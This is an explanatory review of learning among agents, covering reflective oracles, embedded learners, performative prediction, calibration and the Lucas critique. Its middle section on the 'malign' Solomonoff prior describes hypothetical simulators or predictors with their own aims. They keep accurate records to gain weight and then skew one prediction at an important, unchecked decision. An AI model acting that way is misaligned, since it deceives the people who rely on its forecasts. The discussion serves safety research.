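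The remedy is to explore, as in Thompson sampling, where a learner draws one hypothesis at random according to the current weights, acts for a while as if it were true, and then draws again. Leike and colleagues proved that if all players do this over the oracle class, the probability that each is playing nearly a best reply tends to 1 in any computable game, even if the players don't know at first that others exist.

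### Universes that contain the learner

The learners described so far treat their own strategy as something outside the world they learn about. Meulemans and colleagues instead treat each hypothesis as a universe, which describes both what the learner will observe and what it will do. The learner updates on its own moves as well as its observations, so its moves can be evidence about other agents.

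A simplicity prior creates this link by itself. Suppose the learner's strategy takes 100 bits to describe, and an environment with another agent in it takes 120. If the two agents have nothing in common, the universe that combines them takes about 220 bits. If the other agent runs mostly the same program, one description serves for both, and the universe may take only 130. Meulemans and colleagues measure the difference by what they call the degree of functional similarity,

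S = log₂ [ w(π, ν) / (w(π) · w(ν)) ],

where w(π, ν) is the prior weight of the universe in which the learner follows strategy π in environment ν, while w(π) and w(ν) are the total weights of all universes with that strategy and of all universes with that environment. In the example S is about 90 bits. If strategy and environment were independent under the prior, S would be zero everywhere. Meulemans and colleagues prove that under a Solomonoff prior its average is always positive, because universes with similar agents are shorter to describe.

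The link can speed up learning. In the example, the upper limit on the learner's total loss, beyond what it would incur if it knew the true universe, falls from 220 bits to 130. Both numbers are only limits, so the actual saving may be smaller or zero. The limit rises in universes where the other agents are unusually unlike the learner. But averaged over the prior, a learner with linked beliefs never predicts worse than one that holds the same beliefs about itself and about the world without linking them.

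The link also changes what the learner does. Suppose two players each choose to share or grab. If both share, they earn 2 points each, and if both grab, they earn 1 each. If only one grabs, the grabber earns 3 and the sharer earns nothing. Grabbing always earns one point more than sharing against the same move, so standard game theory recommends it, even against an exact copy of oneself. The learner of Meulemans and colleagues takes its own choice as evidence of what the copy will choose, so it compares 2 points for sharing with 1 for grabbing, and shares. Philosophers call this evidential decision theory, and contrast it with causal decision theory, which counts only what an action causes.

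In a repeated version, the learner initially assigns probability α to the other player following the same strategy as itself, and otherwise treats the other's strategy as an independent draw from the same prior. It cares only about the current round. The learner loses one point by sharing and gains two if the other player shares. Its own sharing raises the chance that the other shares by the current probability that the other is a copy, so it shares once this probability exceeds one half. Two identical learners both grab at first, and each round of identical moves raises the probability they assign to facing a copy. If 20% of the prior over strategies belongs to those that keep grabbing as long as the other player does, learners with α above one sixth eventually switch to sharing permanently, and those with a lower α grab forever.

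Meulemans and colleagues argue that Occam's razor favours a large α, because a universe with two identical agents takes about half as many bits as one with two different agents of similar complexity. That is true of any particular pair, but there are far more pairs of different strategies, and their weights add up. If the weights of single strategies sum to 1, α depends only on how many bits the language needs for "the same strategy again" compared with "another strategy follows". If both take the same number of bits, α is one half, and the learners share from the second round. If "the same strategy again" takes three bits more, α is one ninth, and they grab forever. Whether the learners cooperate or stay in permanent conflict can therefore depend on a minor feature of the language that a preference for simplicity does not determine.

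Both outcomes are examples of what Meulemans and colleagues call a subjective embedded equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, each learner counts its own move as evidence and plays a best reply according to its beliefs, and nothing that happens contradicts those beliefs. Meulemans and colleagues prove that learners with a grain of truth approach this equilibrium in repeated games if the learners also give every possible course of play some probability. If the learners share a mixture, their play also approaches an embedded equilibrium, in which everyone agrees on how to judge what would follow from an action that nobody takes.

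Outside repeated games with known payoffs, the concept excludes very little. Meulemans and colleagues prove that any combination of deterministic strategies is a subjective embedded equilibrium for some set of beliefs. Like the two players stuck in matching pennies, a learner may expect disaster from every alternative, and so never try one and discover its mistake. Correct forecasts do not guarantee a correct explanation either. A learner that leaves itself out of its hypotheses can also come to share, because it believes that the environment copies its moves. It is wrong that its sharing causes the other player's, but, as with the analyst who wrongly explained the bank failures, nothing it observes will correct it.

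### Correct forecasts on the path actually played

The economist Thomas Norman showed in 2022 that it is often enough for a learner to predict and reply well along the path of play that actually occurs, rather than after every possible history. Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, extended this approach to AI agents that do not calculate exact best replies. Because language models choose their words partly at random, Kang models an agent as drawing a guess about its opponent's strategy from its current beliefs and replying to that guess. Such agents eventually play nearly as they would in a Nash equilibrium along the actual path of play.

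The theorem does not apply to a game if, for every player, the first of two payoffs is smaller than the second. The first is what the player gets by openly committing to the best single move, when the opponent then makes its own best reply (the one worst for the player, if there are several). The second is the most the player can get when it knows the probabilities of the opponent's moves and the opponent has chosen them to keep that payoff as low as possible. In matching pennies, with 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, the two payoffs are 0 and one half, so the theorem does not apply. In Nachbar's corridor game they are 1 and one half, so the weaker demand makes that game tractable.

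Kang tested the theory by having Qwen 3.5-27B, a small open reasoning model, play against itself in five repeated games ranging from the prisoner's dilemma to marketing promotions. The theory predicts that an agent that forecasts only its opponent's next move will find equilibria of a single round but fail to sustain cooperation that depends on future rewards, while an agent that guesses its opponent's whole strategy and plans ahead will do both. The simulation results matched both predictions. However, the theorem assumes a grain of truth and doesn't explain where a model would get one. Self-play may also make the task unusually easy, since the opponent reasons just as the model does.

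### One oracle among many

No computer can run a reflective oracle, but Leike and colleagues show how to approximate one. Their procedure starts with rough answers to a few questions and runs the relevant programs for a few steps to check that the answers are consistent. Each later stage adds a question, refines the earlier answers and runs the programs for longer, backtracking when it finds no consistent way to continue. Every answer eventually settles, but there is no general way to tell when it has. Stopping the procedure by a computable rule yields an ordinary program, as it does with approximations to Solomonoff's predictor, so the oracle theorems don't protect a real learner from Putnam's opponent.

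There are also many reflective oracles, and they can give different predictions of what the players will do. Suppose A and B meet in the corridor. Each asks an oracle whether the other will choose left with a probability above one half, then goes right if the answer is yes and left if it is no. Under one oracle, A goes left and B goes right; under a second, they do the reverse; and under a third, both toss a coin. All three are valid reflective oracles. If A consults the second and B consults the first, each expects the other to go left, and they collide on the right, though each has reasoned correctly from its own oracle. Meulemans and colleagues propose replacing the oracle with a universal predictor that can reason about agents who use that same predictor, but this also assumes that the agents share a predictor.

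Description length does not select the oracle, because the programs are equally short whichever one they consult. The choice of oracle can also add a great deal of information. Wyeth and colleagues note that any probability distribution over sequences, however uncomputable, becomes computable with some reflective oracle. They find it hard to justify assuming that all players use the same oracle, but speculate that the assumption might suit members of a common culture or the parts of a single mind. In the corridor, a custom of keeping left or right plays the role of the shared oracle. People learn such a custom from one another, and a stranger with the same simplicity prior but a different custom would still walk into them.

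## The argument that simple hypotheses may contain agents who anticipate the learner

A hypothesis class wide enough to cover every agent the learner might meet also contains programs that describe whole universes, and some of those universes may have inhabitants who can reason about the learner. In a 2016 blog post, Paul Christiano argued that this makes the Solomonoff prior, the simplicity prior over all programs, "malign", because the inhabitants could skew its predictions at moments that matter to them. They could do this even though the learner will never meet them and, as far as it can tell, they exist only inside one of its hypotheses.

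### From a short program to a bent prediction

Suppose a learner with this prior predicts the signal from a camera. The plain hypothesis describes the laws of our universe and the camera's location in it. The simulators' hypothesis describes another universe, whose inhabitants produce a copy of the signal. Christiano's argument that the simulators' hypothesis could outweigh the plain one has five steps. The byte counts are rough guesses from the standard restatement of the argument, *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020).

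1. A short program can describe a universe, because description length ignores how long the program runs. Xu's example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to their neighbours. In the most favourable programming language its rules take 6 bytes.
2. Some of these universes produce reasoners. Another 8 bytes might specify a starting pattern from which intelligent life evolves. The program does not have to describe the life itself.
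3. The program needs a rule for reading its output from somewhere in the universe, such as "report this cell at regular intervals". That might take 2 bytes, which brings the total to 16 bytes, or 128 bits.
4. The inhabitants discover that their physics is simple, and that what they do therefore affects the predictions of anyone with a simplicity prior. They simulate other universes, find a learner about to make an important decision, and write out its data wherever a short rule would read them.
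5. The hypothesis keeps its weight because the data match. At the important moment the inhabitants write something else, and the learner predicts whatever suits them.

One might object that a program that predicts correctly and then switches must be longer than one that keeps predicting correctly. Xu replies that the program's inhabitants form the plan to switch, so it isn't written into the program and adds no bits.

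### The bits needed to find the data

A program could read data from a vast number of places in a universe. The plain hypothesis has to specify the planet, the device, the moment when recording begins and the way the signal becomes bits, and this may take far more bits than the laws of physics. The simulators must pick out the same data, but they can skip data that nobody uses for an important decision, and learners whose programming language makes the simulators' universe long to describe. Xu guesses that between one universe in a million and one in a billion uses a suitable language, and that one decision in a thousand is important. By these estimates, skipping the rest saves 30 to 40 bits.

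The simulators might not try, however. In *Response to What does the universal prior actually look like*, a 2021 exchange with Michael Cohen, Christiano notes that even a 1% chance that they try adds only 7 bits to the length of their hypothesis. If they otherwise weight possible data as the learner's prior does, their hypothesis is as long as the plain one, plus 135 bits for the simulators and their choice, minus the saving. On these figures, it is about 100 bits too long to compete.

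But Wyeth (2025) points out in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* that, under the Solomonoff prior, the observations could just as well come from the inside of a star or a random dust cloud. The plain hypothesis needs extra bits to rule these out, while the hypothesis with simulators does not, because simulators who care only about decision makers never consider them. If learners' sensors account for less than about one part in 10^30 of the places a program might read, weighted by the prior, this further saving makes up the missing 100 bits. Nobody has a reliable estimate of that share, or of the bytes needed to specify a universe with intelligent life, so the comparison could go either way.

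Wyeth once dismissed the argument, reasoning that if a sound method of inference takes the possibility of simulators seriously, then so should we, and there is no attack. Wyeth's view changed because the Solomonoff prior does not presume that a computer inside the world makes the predictions. People know that whatever makes inferences about our universe is part of it. A learner without that knowledge assigns low probability to its data coming from a robot's sensor, so the simulators' hypothesis gains weight by explaining a fact that needed no explanation. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, set out to define such failures precisely for AIXI and to prove that they occur.

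Wei Dai, whom Wyeth quotes, gets near-equal lengths in a different way. Suppose the simulators' universe has the same laws as ours and differs only in its starting conditions, and the simulators build a trillion physical copies of the learner's planet. Dai argues that each copy takes about as many bits to locate as the original, so together the copies get far more weight than the original. After interfering with one copy, the simulators can reuse its resources to build another that matches everything the learner has seen so far, so the simulators' share of the weight need not fall over time.

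Wyeth answers that a hypothesis of this kind must also specify when the simulators interfere. Fewer than 1,024 moments have descriptions shorter than ten bits, so moments with short descriptions become rare, and the learner should eventually conclude that nobody will interfere. That could take many years, though, and the learner would suspect interference most around important decisions.

Wyeth still guesses that the prior is probably not malign in practice, because the simulators would have to meet so many conditions. Their universe must be simple and must produce intelligent life fairly early, since a very late date may take many bits to specify. They must have enormous computing power and care a great deal about universes they can never visit. They may also have to coordinate with rival simulators, since rivals with opposite aims might cancel each other out. Xu replies that the prior's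 weight falls so steeply with a hypothesis's length that a single universe could dominate any given decision, and that a hundred equal rivals could each act with a probability of 1%.

### A rival ten bits shorter than the truth

Suppose the simulators' hypothesis is 10 bits shorter than the plain one, but the plain one is true. The simulators' hypothesis then starts with 1,024 times the weight of the plain one. This ratio stays the same as long as both predict the same data, so if every other hypothesis is ruled out, the false one still has 99.9% of the probability after a million observations.

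Then the simulators write a 0 where the camera produces a 1. The learner gave the 1 a probability of about 0.1%, so it loses 10 bits. This one observation eliminates the simulators' hypothesis, because it gave the 1 a probability of zero. A rival hypothesis that instead began to treat each bit as a coin toss would last longer. After ten observations, it and the plain hypothesis would have equal weight, and after ten more, the plain hypothesis would have 99.9%.

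In a review of Xu's essay, John Wentworth objects that the argument must be overlooking something, because the regret bound limits the learner's total excess loss in every computable world. Simulators lose weight when they make false predictions, so with enough data their influence disappears. On this view, a learner only needs to observe for long enough before anyone relies on it, although no general method can compute how long that is.

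The bound limits the total loss but not its timing. If the plain hypothesis is 1,000 bits long and always right, the learner's total loss is at most 1,000 bits, so it can suffer a 10-bit loss at most 100 times. Over a trillion predictions, 100 such losses would hardly affect the average. But the simulators choose when they happen, and one false prediction may be enough for their purposes if the learner responds by doing something irreversible. A long period of observation doesn't help if the simulators predict correctly throughout it.

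Some predictions are also never tested. According to a reply to Wentworth on the same page, the simulators need only recognise important decisions on which the learner gets no feedback. Suppose the learner forecasts the results of two policies and its user adopts the one with the better forecast. Nobody will observe the result of the other policy, so the simulators can make a good policy look disastrous without their hypothesis losing weight. The bank analyst's mistake persisted for the same reason, but that evidence was missing by accident, whereas the simulators would exploit the lack of evidence.

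Wentworth adds that the guarantee of good prediction fails anyway when the world contains the learner or reacts to its output, because such a world may not be computable and so may lie outside the hypothesis class. Wentworth therefore expects a good theory of learners that are part of their world to solve both problems. The reply questions this, because a learner with a reflective oracle seems to face the same simulators.

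### What the simulators would have to know

In the exchange with Christiano, Cohen doubts that the inhabitants of a program could find out where it reads its output. They can study the instructions that run their universe, but the instructions for writing output leave no trace in it. Cohen considers a small program with 80 writing instructions, each of which may write a 0, write a 1 or do nothing. That leaves 3^80 equally likely combinations, or about 127 bits of uncertainty, which the inhabitants cannot reduce however intelligent they are. Cohen thinks sensible inhabitants would not devote many resources to such a gamble, so a hypothesis in which they do needs extra bits to specify their odd behaviour.

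Christiano replies that the plain hypothesis faces the same problem, because hardly any program that computes our universe reads its output from one particular camera. The inhabitants can also send their message through many channels at once. If physics were the Game of Life, a rule for recovering the data on a hard drive moving through the grid would be very complex, but the inhabitants could build a signal that the simplest rules would pick up. The camera has the advantage of coming earlier in history, when there is less else to read, but Christiano thinks this advantage is small. The two sides again disagree about numbers of bits, which neither calculates.

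In *Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?*, the blogger nostalgebraist (2024) raises a different difficulty. Simulators who live inside a program can influence the Solomonoff prior but cannot predict it, because it is uncomputable and they cannot simulate anyone who really uses it. They can simulate people who use a practical approximation, but such an approximation would favour programs that give answers quickly. A program that has to run a universe until it produces simulators is extremely slow, so the simulators inside it could not influence the approximation.

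One commenter answers that prediction does not require simulation. One of ten expert advisers to a government can guess which signals of competence the government will trust without simulating it, and simulators might likewise work out in general terms what learners elsewhere do. Nostalgebraist accepts that understanding a search well enough to steer it might take less effort than running it, but thinks the argument depends on whether it does. Reflective oracles would let the simulators and the learner reason about each other directly. But several answers may be consistent, as in the corridor, and if the simulators react to what they foresee, the only consistent message may be random noise.

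The choice of language for the prior also matters. Leike and Hutter (2015) argue in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that an unlucky or hostile choice can make AIXI misbehave drastically. As a defence, Xu suggests making the language depend on precise details of history. Simulators would then have to reproduce that history exactly to learn which language the learner uses. Otherwise, they would lose the 20 to 30 bits they saved by choosing suitable targets.

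### Learners with limited computing power

No real learner can simulate a universe until civilisations appear in it, so the argument gives no reason to think that any existing AI system contains simulators. A weaker point could still apply to real systems. If the hypothesis behind a system's predictions includes something with its own aims, a good record and low regret do not rule out an error timed to serve those aims.

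Suppose a learner considers only programs of up to N bits that answer within T steps. According to a comment on Wyeth's essay, the regret bound still holds against every program within these limits. The limits exclude slow universes full of simulators, but they also exclude any full description of our own universe, according to another comment. The winning program will be some efficient predictor that nobody chose for its aims. If it has aims, it can err only when that serves them and stay well within the bound.

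A milder remedy is the speed prior, which adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. For a universe that needs 10^60 steps, this would add about 200 bits, far more than the 10-bit advantage. However, *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* argues that a program can be both short and fast if it reasons about what simulators would probably do, without running them.

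Vanessa Kosoy, in another review of Xu's essay, therefore regards the danger as general. It requires a preference for simple explanations, hypotheses that refer directly to the learner's own observations, and enough reasoning ability to work out what simulators would want. Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, likewise argues that the danger does not depend on the Solomonoff prior. The reply to Wentworth treats realistic cases as less worrying, because a learner that runs a hypothesis much cleverer than itself is already using its computing power badly.

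Kosoy proposes that hypotheses describe the world's laws without reference to the learner's observations, so they no longer need extra bits to locate the camera. The learner could then refuse to act whenever any hypothesis with more than a billionth of the weight disagreed. This protects the learner only if the true hypothesis is at most about 30 bits longer than the simulators' hypothesis, and Kosoy's critics doubt that the change would reduce the difference that much.

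For neural networks, the answer may depend on the design. *Some problems with making induction benign* extends the worry to convolutional networks, which reuse the same parameters at many positions, if they are large enough to simulate the Game of Life. It also reports Christiano's view that networks are probably safe if they never reuse a parameter. Each step of computation in such a network needs its own parameters, so a long-running universe has no short description.

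## The view that a forecaster can stay calibrated whatever the reaction

The learners described so far need the true explanation of other people's behaviour among their hypotheses. Researchers who study calibration require only that a forecaster's probabilities match how often the predicted events happen, even when the forecasts influence those events. They can often guarantee this without a theory of how people will react.

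### Forecasts that come true after publication

The idea began as a reply to Morgenstern. In 1954 Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished private predictions, which don't affect events, from public ones, which may. They studied prices, while Simon studied elections, where a forecast can draw voters to the leader or the underdog.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner use a square diagram to explain why a continuous reaction function always has a self-consistent forecast, as all three had shown. The horizontal axis shows the forecast, the vertical axis shows the resulting probability, and the two are equal along the diagonal. The reaction function starts on the left edge, on or above the diagonal, and ends on the right edge, on or below it. Because the function is continuous, its graph must meet the diagonal somewhere, and the forecast at that point is self-consistent.

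Suppose a newspaper gives a candidate a probability p of winning, and some voters like to back winners, so the actual probability becomes q = 0.2 + 0.6p. A forecast of 0.9 is too high, because it makes the actual probability 0.74. Setting q equal to p gives 0.5, the only forecast that equals the probability it produces.

A newspaper that doesn't know this function can find the fixed point by refitting. It publishes a forecast for many similar races, counts how often the candidates win, and publishes that frequency as its next forecast. If its first forecast is 0.9, the next three are 0.74, 0.644 and 0.586. Each refit cuts the distance to 0.5 by 40%, so after ten refits the forecast is within 0.003 of 0.5.

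Machine-learning engineers do much the same when they retrain a model on data that the previous version influenced. In 2020 Juan Perdomo and Tijana Zrnic, with Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, proved that retraining converges on a single fixed point if ε < γ/β. The symbols mean:

- ε is the sensitivity of the data. If the model's parameters change by some amount, the distribution of the data moves by at most ε times that amount. The distance between two distributions is the least work needed to turn one into the other, counting how much probability moves and how far.
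- γ is the least curvature of the loss as the parameters change. A large γ means that the loss rises steeply away from the best parameters.
- β limits how fast the slope of the loss changes when the data or the parameters change.

Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the fixed point by at most εβ/γ. In the election example, with squared error as the loss, γ and β are both 2 and ε is 0.6, so the factor is again 0.6.

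Retraining can fail when people react more strongly, even if a fixed point exists. Suppose voters rally to the underdog, so that q = 1.25 − 1.5p, with a floor at 0 and a ceiling at 1. The fixed point is again 0.5, but a newspaper that starts at 0.6 moves to 0.35, 0.725 and 0.1625, then alternates between 1 and 0 forever. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that the condition is easier to meet when only part of the data reacts. If that part never exceeds half, ε can be twice as large. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) finds a similar threshold for forecasts that give a range guaranteed to contain the outcome in, say, 90% of cases. Once the sensitivity reaches 1, no method can provide that guarantee at the fixed point.

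### Stable and optimal forecasts

A model is performatively stable if no other model does better on the data the first model brings about. It is performatively optimal if it has the lowest loss when each model is scored on the data it would itself bring about. The fixed points of retraining are stable but need not be optimal.

In the first election example, the stable forecast of 0.5 has an expected squared error of 0.25. If the newspaper published 0 instead, the candidate would win 20% of the time, and the expected error would be only 0.20. A forecast of 1 also has an expected error of 0.20. The stable forecast therefore has the highest expected error, and a newspaper that cared only about reducing its error would have a reason to abandon it. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) constructs a family of problems in which the stable model is the worst one whenever ε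 is between γ/(2β) and γ/β, so retraining converges to the worst model.

The 2020 paper also proved that stable and optimal models lie close together when reactions are weak. The distance between them is at most 2Lε/γ, where L limits how fast the loss changes with the data. In the election example this bound is 1.2, which is uninformative because forecasts between 0 and 1 can't differ by more than 1. If the sensitivity ε were 0.05 instead of 0.6, the bound would be 0.1. Stability is also much easier to check than optimality. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that checking stability takes only data collected under the model itself, while checking optimality requires knowing what would have happened under every other model.

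### When no single forecast is right

Suppose a health office vaccinates whenever the published probability of an outbreak is at least 0.5, and vaccination always works. Any forecast below 0.5 then makes an outbreak certain, and any other forecast prevents it, so every fixed forecast is wrong by at least 0.5. A repeatedly retrained forecaster would publish 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on.

The forecaster could now toss a fair coin each season to decide whether to publish 0.49 or 0.51. Outbreaks happen in about half the seasons, so the forecasts are calibrated to within 0.01 when grouped together. But each forecast is badly wrong on its own, because an outbreak always follows 0.49 and never follows 0.51.

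In *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics*, Foster and Hart (2018) argue for pooling forecasts that are nearly equal. In their example, rain falls on 10 of the 200 days with a forecast of 30.01% and on 80 of the 100 days with a forecast of 29.99%. Counted separately, both forecasts are far off, but together they give 90 rainy days in 300, or 30%. They call a forecaster who passes this less strict test smoothly calibrated. Pooling suits people who respond in nearly the same way to nearly equal forecasts, but the health office does not respond that way, and the pooled record hides how much outcomes differ between such forecasts, which the office would want to know.

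### Balancing past errors

Ordinary calibration, which counts each forecast value separately, is also possible if the opponent has to act before it sees the forecast. Foster and Vohra proved this in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998). The forecaster must randomise, because some sequence of events will leave any deterministic forecaster poorly calibrated. Randomising can bring the stated probabilities and the observed frequencies as close together as desired. According to *Faster online calibration without randomization* (Gupta and Ramdas, 2022), the opponent in such theorems can see everything the forecaster does except the random draw.

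Foster and Hart (2021), in *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*, give an especially simple procedure for yes-or-no events:

1. Use only the forecasts 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.
2. Keep a gap for each forecast, which is the number of events that followed it minus the number it implied. If 19 events followed 50 forecasts of 0.3, the gap is 19 − 15 = 4. If 14 events followed 40 forecasts of 0.4, the gap is 14 − 16 = −2.
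3. If some forecast has a gap of zero, publish it.
4. Otherwise, find two neighbouring forecasts of which the lower has a positive gap and the upper a negative one. Such a pair must exist, because a forecast of 0 can never be too high and a forecast of 1 can never be too low.
5. Choose between the two at random, giving more weight to the one with the smaller gap. Here the forecaster publishes 0.3 with probability 1/3 and 0.4 with probability 2/3.

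If the event happens, it either widens the gap at 0.3 or narrows the gap at 0.4. If it doesn't happen, the effects are reversed. The odds make these effects nearly cancel. The sum of the squared gaps starts at 20, and its expected value afterwards is 20.7 if the event happens and 20.4 if it does not. If the forecaster simply published 0.3 and the event happened, the sum would rise to 26.1. A variant that works with average gaps limits the long-run error to half the distance between neighbouring forecasts, which is 0.05 here.

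Foster and Hart call the method "backcasting" because none of its steps concerns the future, and they only make sure that the past record can hardly get worse.

### Opponents who see the forecast

The procedure fails if the other agent sees the forecast before acting. The agent can then make the event happen exactly when the forecast probability is below one half, as in the health office example, and the calibration error then never falls below one half.

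Foster and Hart constructed a procedure that achieves smooth calibration without randomising, so it works whether the other side sees the forecast or computes it by running the same program. The guarantee holds even against Putnam's opponent, who has a copy of the learner. Against that opponent, a forecaster can alternate between 49.99% and 50.01%, and half the events will happen. The forecaster still gives the outcome that occurs a probability of only 49.99% each time, for a log loss of slightly more than one bit per round, as Putnam's proof requires. Smooth calibration therefore guarantees an accurate account of how often events happen, but no skill at predicting which ones will.

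The same guarantee also leads to self-consistent forecasts in cases where retraining cannot. If people react to forecasts according to a fixed, continuous rule, a smoothly calibrated forecaster must spend most rounds close to a fixed point of that rule. For the voters who rally to the underdog, its forecasts would settle near 0.5 instead of swinging between 0 and 1.

Calibration also matters when players forecast each other. If they reply to ordinary calibrated forecasts, their average play approaches a correlated equilibrium, which is a pattern of play that a shared signal, such as a traffic light, could produce and that nobody gains by departing from. With smoothly calibrated forecasts, they play close to a Nash equilibrium in almost every round. Foster and Young's impossibility theorem does not rule this out, because it assumes exact best replies and these players' replies are only approximately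 best.

### A thousand tests

A calibrated forecast can still be wrong about particular groups. A hospital's forecasts of heart disease might match the overall frequency while being too low for smokers and too high for everyone else. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, therefore applies many tests to the forecaster at once. A test is a function c(x, p) with values between −1 and 1, where x is what the forecaster knows about the case and p is the forecast. The forecaster's error on the test is the absolute value of the average of c(x, p) · (y − p), where y is the outcome. For example, a test that equals 1 for smokers and 0 for everyone else compares forecasts with outcomes among smokers.

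The forecaster learns to pass the tests as follows:

1. For each new case, it weights its past errors by how similarly the tests treat the old case and the new one.
2. It looks for a forecast at which the weighted errors cancel out. If they still show past forecasts to be too low when it tries 1, it publishes 1. If they show them to be too high when it tries 0, it publishes 0.
3. It publishes the forecast, observes the outcome and moves on to the next case, until it has seen n cases and used n prediction rules.
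4. From then on, it picks one of those n rules at random for each new case.

With m tests that are continuous in p, Perdomo proves that the error on every test is at most

√(m/n) + 4√((ln m + ln(1/δ))/n),

except with probability δ. For 10,000 cases, 1,000 tests and 95% confidence, the two terms are 0.32 and 0.13, so the limit is 0.44. That is a weak promise, since a forecaster who always published 0.5 could never have an error above 0.5 on a yes-or-no event. A million cases would bring the limit down to 0.044. If all 1,000 tests are linear in what the forecaster knows, a better bound applies, and 10,000 cases are enough for a limit of 0.14.

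The theorem allows the reaction to change abruptly as the forecast changes. This matters in practice because school counsellors, for instance, often give extra attention to pupils whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a fixed threshold. The theorem does assume that the reaction rule stays the same and that forecasts change only outcomes. An applicant who rearranges personal finances to get a better score from a bank's model breaks the second assumption. The online procedure in the first three steps needs neither assumption, but its guarantee covers only the record so far.

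None of this requires a prior over reactions or a grain of truth about them. Simplicity matters only through the number of tests. Ten bits are enough to name any one of 1,000 tests. Each further bit doubles the number of tests that can be named, and the forecaster then needs twice as many cases to keep the first term of the bound unchanged.

### Passing every test and explaining nothing

Perdomo also gives the strongest objection to relying on such tests. Suppose an event happens with probability p + 0.01 if the forecast p is at most 0.5, and with probability p − 0.01 if it is higher. No fixed forecast matches the probability it produces, but a forecaster who picks at random between 0.5 and a number just above it passes every continuous test almost perfectly. The event then happens half the time, and the squared error is about 0.25, the same as forecasting 0.5 for a fair coin toss, so the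 forecasts explain none of the variance in the outcomes. If the forecaster published 0 instead, the event would happen 1% of the time and the squared error would be 0.01.

Perdomo proves that a forecaster who passes the right tests is performatively stable, but the tests do not guide the forecaster towards the optimum. For example, both self-consistent forecasts for Merton's bank, 2% and 90%, would pass them.

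Calibration is weak evidence of expertise, even when nobody reacts to the forecasts. If it rains every other day, a forecaster who says 100% on rainy days and 0% on dry days is calibrated, and so is one who always says 50%. Foster and Hart (2023) use this example in *Calibeating* to argue that the Brier score, the average squared error, is a better measure of expertise. The Brier score is the sum of a calibration score and a refinement score, which measures how well the forecaster sorts days into likely and unlikely ones. Both forecasters have a calibration score of 0, but the first has a Brier score of 0 and the second has 0.25.

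Some guarantees are even easier to meet. Perdomo and Recht (2025) show in *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* that if a forecaster always predicts the previous outcome, 0 or 1, the average forecast after T rounds is within 1/T of the overall frequency. A forecaster whose values must exceed the outcome in 90% of rounds can name the highest possible value in nine rounds out of ten and the lowest in the tenth, without looking at any data.

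A good calibration record is therefore weak evidence that a forecaster understands the people who react to the forecasts. By June 2019 the American site FiveThirtyEight had given 107,962 events a chance of about 10%, and 9% of them happened. Foster and Hart think such records are unsurprising because calibration is so easy, though they don't suggest that these forecasters balance their errors on purpose.

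Calibration is still useful to people who act on someone else's forecasts. Foster and Hart describe a large online retailer whose old model was not calibrated, so its purchasing team had learned to order more than the model forecast. When a more accurate and calibrated model replaced it, the retailer lost money until the team stopped ordering extra. *Calibeating* describes a way to correct any forecaster's calibration errors while keeping its skill at sorting, so a learner with a simplicity prior can have both expertise and calibration.

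### Learning from rival methods

The philosopher Gerhard Schurz defends a different guarantee that also needs no assumption about the world. Schurz's "meta-inductivist" predicts by drawing on other methods according to their past success. The obvious version, which copies the most successful method so far, is vulnerable to what Schurz calls deceivers, methods that predict badly whenever the meta-inductivist favours them. Suppose that, of two methods, the one with the better record is always wrong the next day and the other is right. Each is right about half the time, but a learner that copies the leader is always wrong.

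Schurz's remedy is to average the methods' predictions, weighting each method by its success. A deceiver then can't gain much by failing when the learner favours it, because the learner never relies on one method alone. In the long run, the learner does about as well as the best method available to it. Perdomo and Recht give a bound of this kind for log loss, under which a forecaster's total loss exceeds that of the best of N methods by at most log₂ N bits. A learner could thus average its simplicity-prior mixture with one other method and do at most one bit worse in total than that other method. As with the bank analyst, the comparison holds the outcomes fixed.

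Perdomo and Recht add that the bound also covers "second-guessing" experts, who see the learner's forecast before making their own. The learner has to find a forecast that remains balanced after the experts respond, which may be impossible if they change their answers abruptly. If an outbreak happens exactly when the published probability is below 0.5, an expert who sees that probability can always answer correctly with 1 or 0. The learner has a squared error of at least 0.25 in every round, and no choice of weights can reduce its error to the expert's.

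## The view that simplicity should be sought in people's aims, not their past behaviour

A government choosing between policies needs a theory of why people act as they do, unlike a forecaster who only balances past errors. The government has to forecast what would happen under each policy, and it has usually tried only one of them. Economists in Robert Lucas's tradition therefore look for a short description of what people want, what limits them and what they expect, and use it to work out how people would behave under each policy.

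Two Norwegian economists had earlier versions of this idea. In the 1930s Ragnar Frisch called an economic relation autonomous if it would still hold when other relations changed. His student Trygve Haavelmo illustrated this in 1944 with a car. A driver who tests the car on a flat, dry road can find a precise relation between the pressure on the accelerator and the car's top speed. The relation is simple and fits every test, but it may break down if part of the engine changes, while the laws of friction and heat would still hold.

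### The Lucas critique

Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), turned this kind of argument against the large statistical models that governments used to compare policies. In such a model, the state of the economy in the next period is

y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ, ε(t)),

where y(t) is the current state, x(t) stands for policy and other outside influences, θ is a list of numbers that economists estimate from past data, and ε(t) is chance. To compare policies, an adviser feeds in different values of x and leaves θ alone. But θ summarises the decisions of households and firms, and these depend on what they expect policy to be. Lucas therefore replaced θ with θ(λ), where λ describes the rule by which the government sets policy. A new rule changes θ as well as x, and data from a single rule reveal only one value of the function θ(λ).

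A household might spend 90% of what it regards as its lasting income. Because its income has always fluctuated, it has learned to move its estimate of that lasting income 30% of the way towards what it actually receives each year. When its income rises by $1,000, it spends $270 more in the first year. A statistician who has watched it for decades will predict the same response to any rise. But if the government announces a permanent supplement of $1,000 a year and the household believes it, the household will immediately spend $900 more. The error in the statistician's forecast eventually disappears in this case, but Lucas shows that it never does if the supplement grows at a steady rate.

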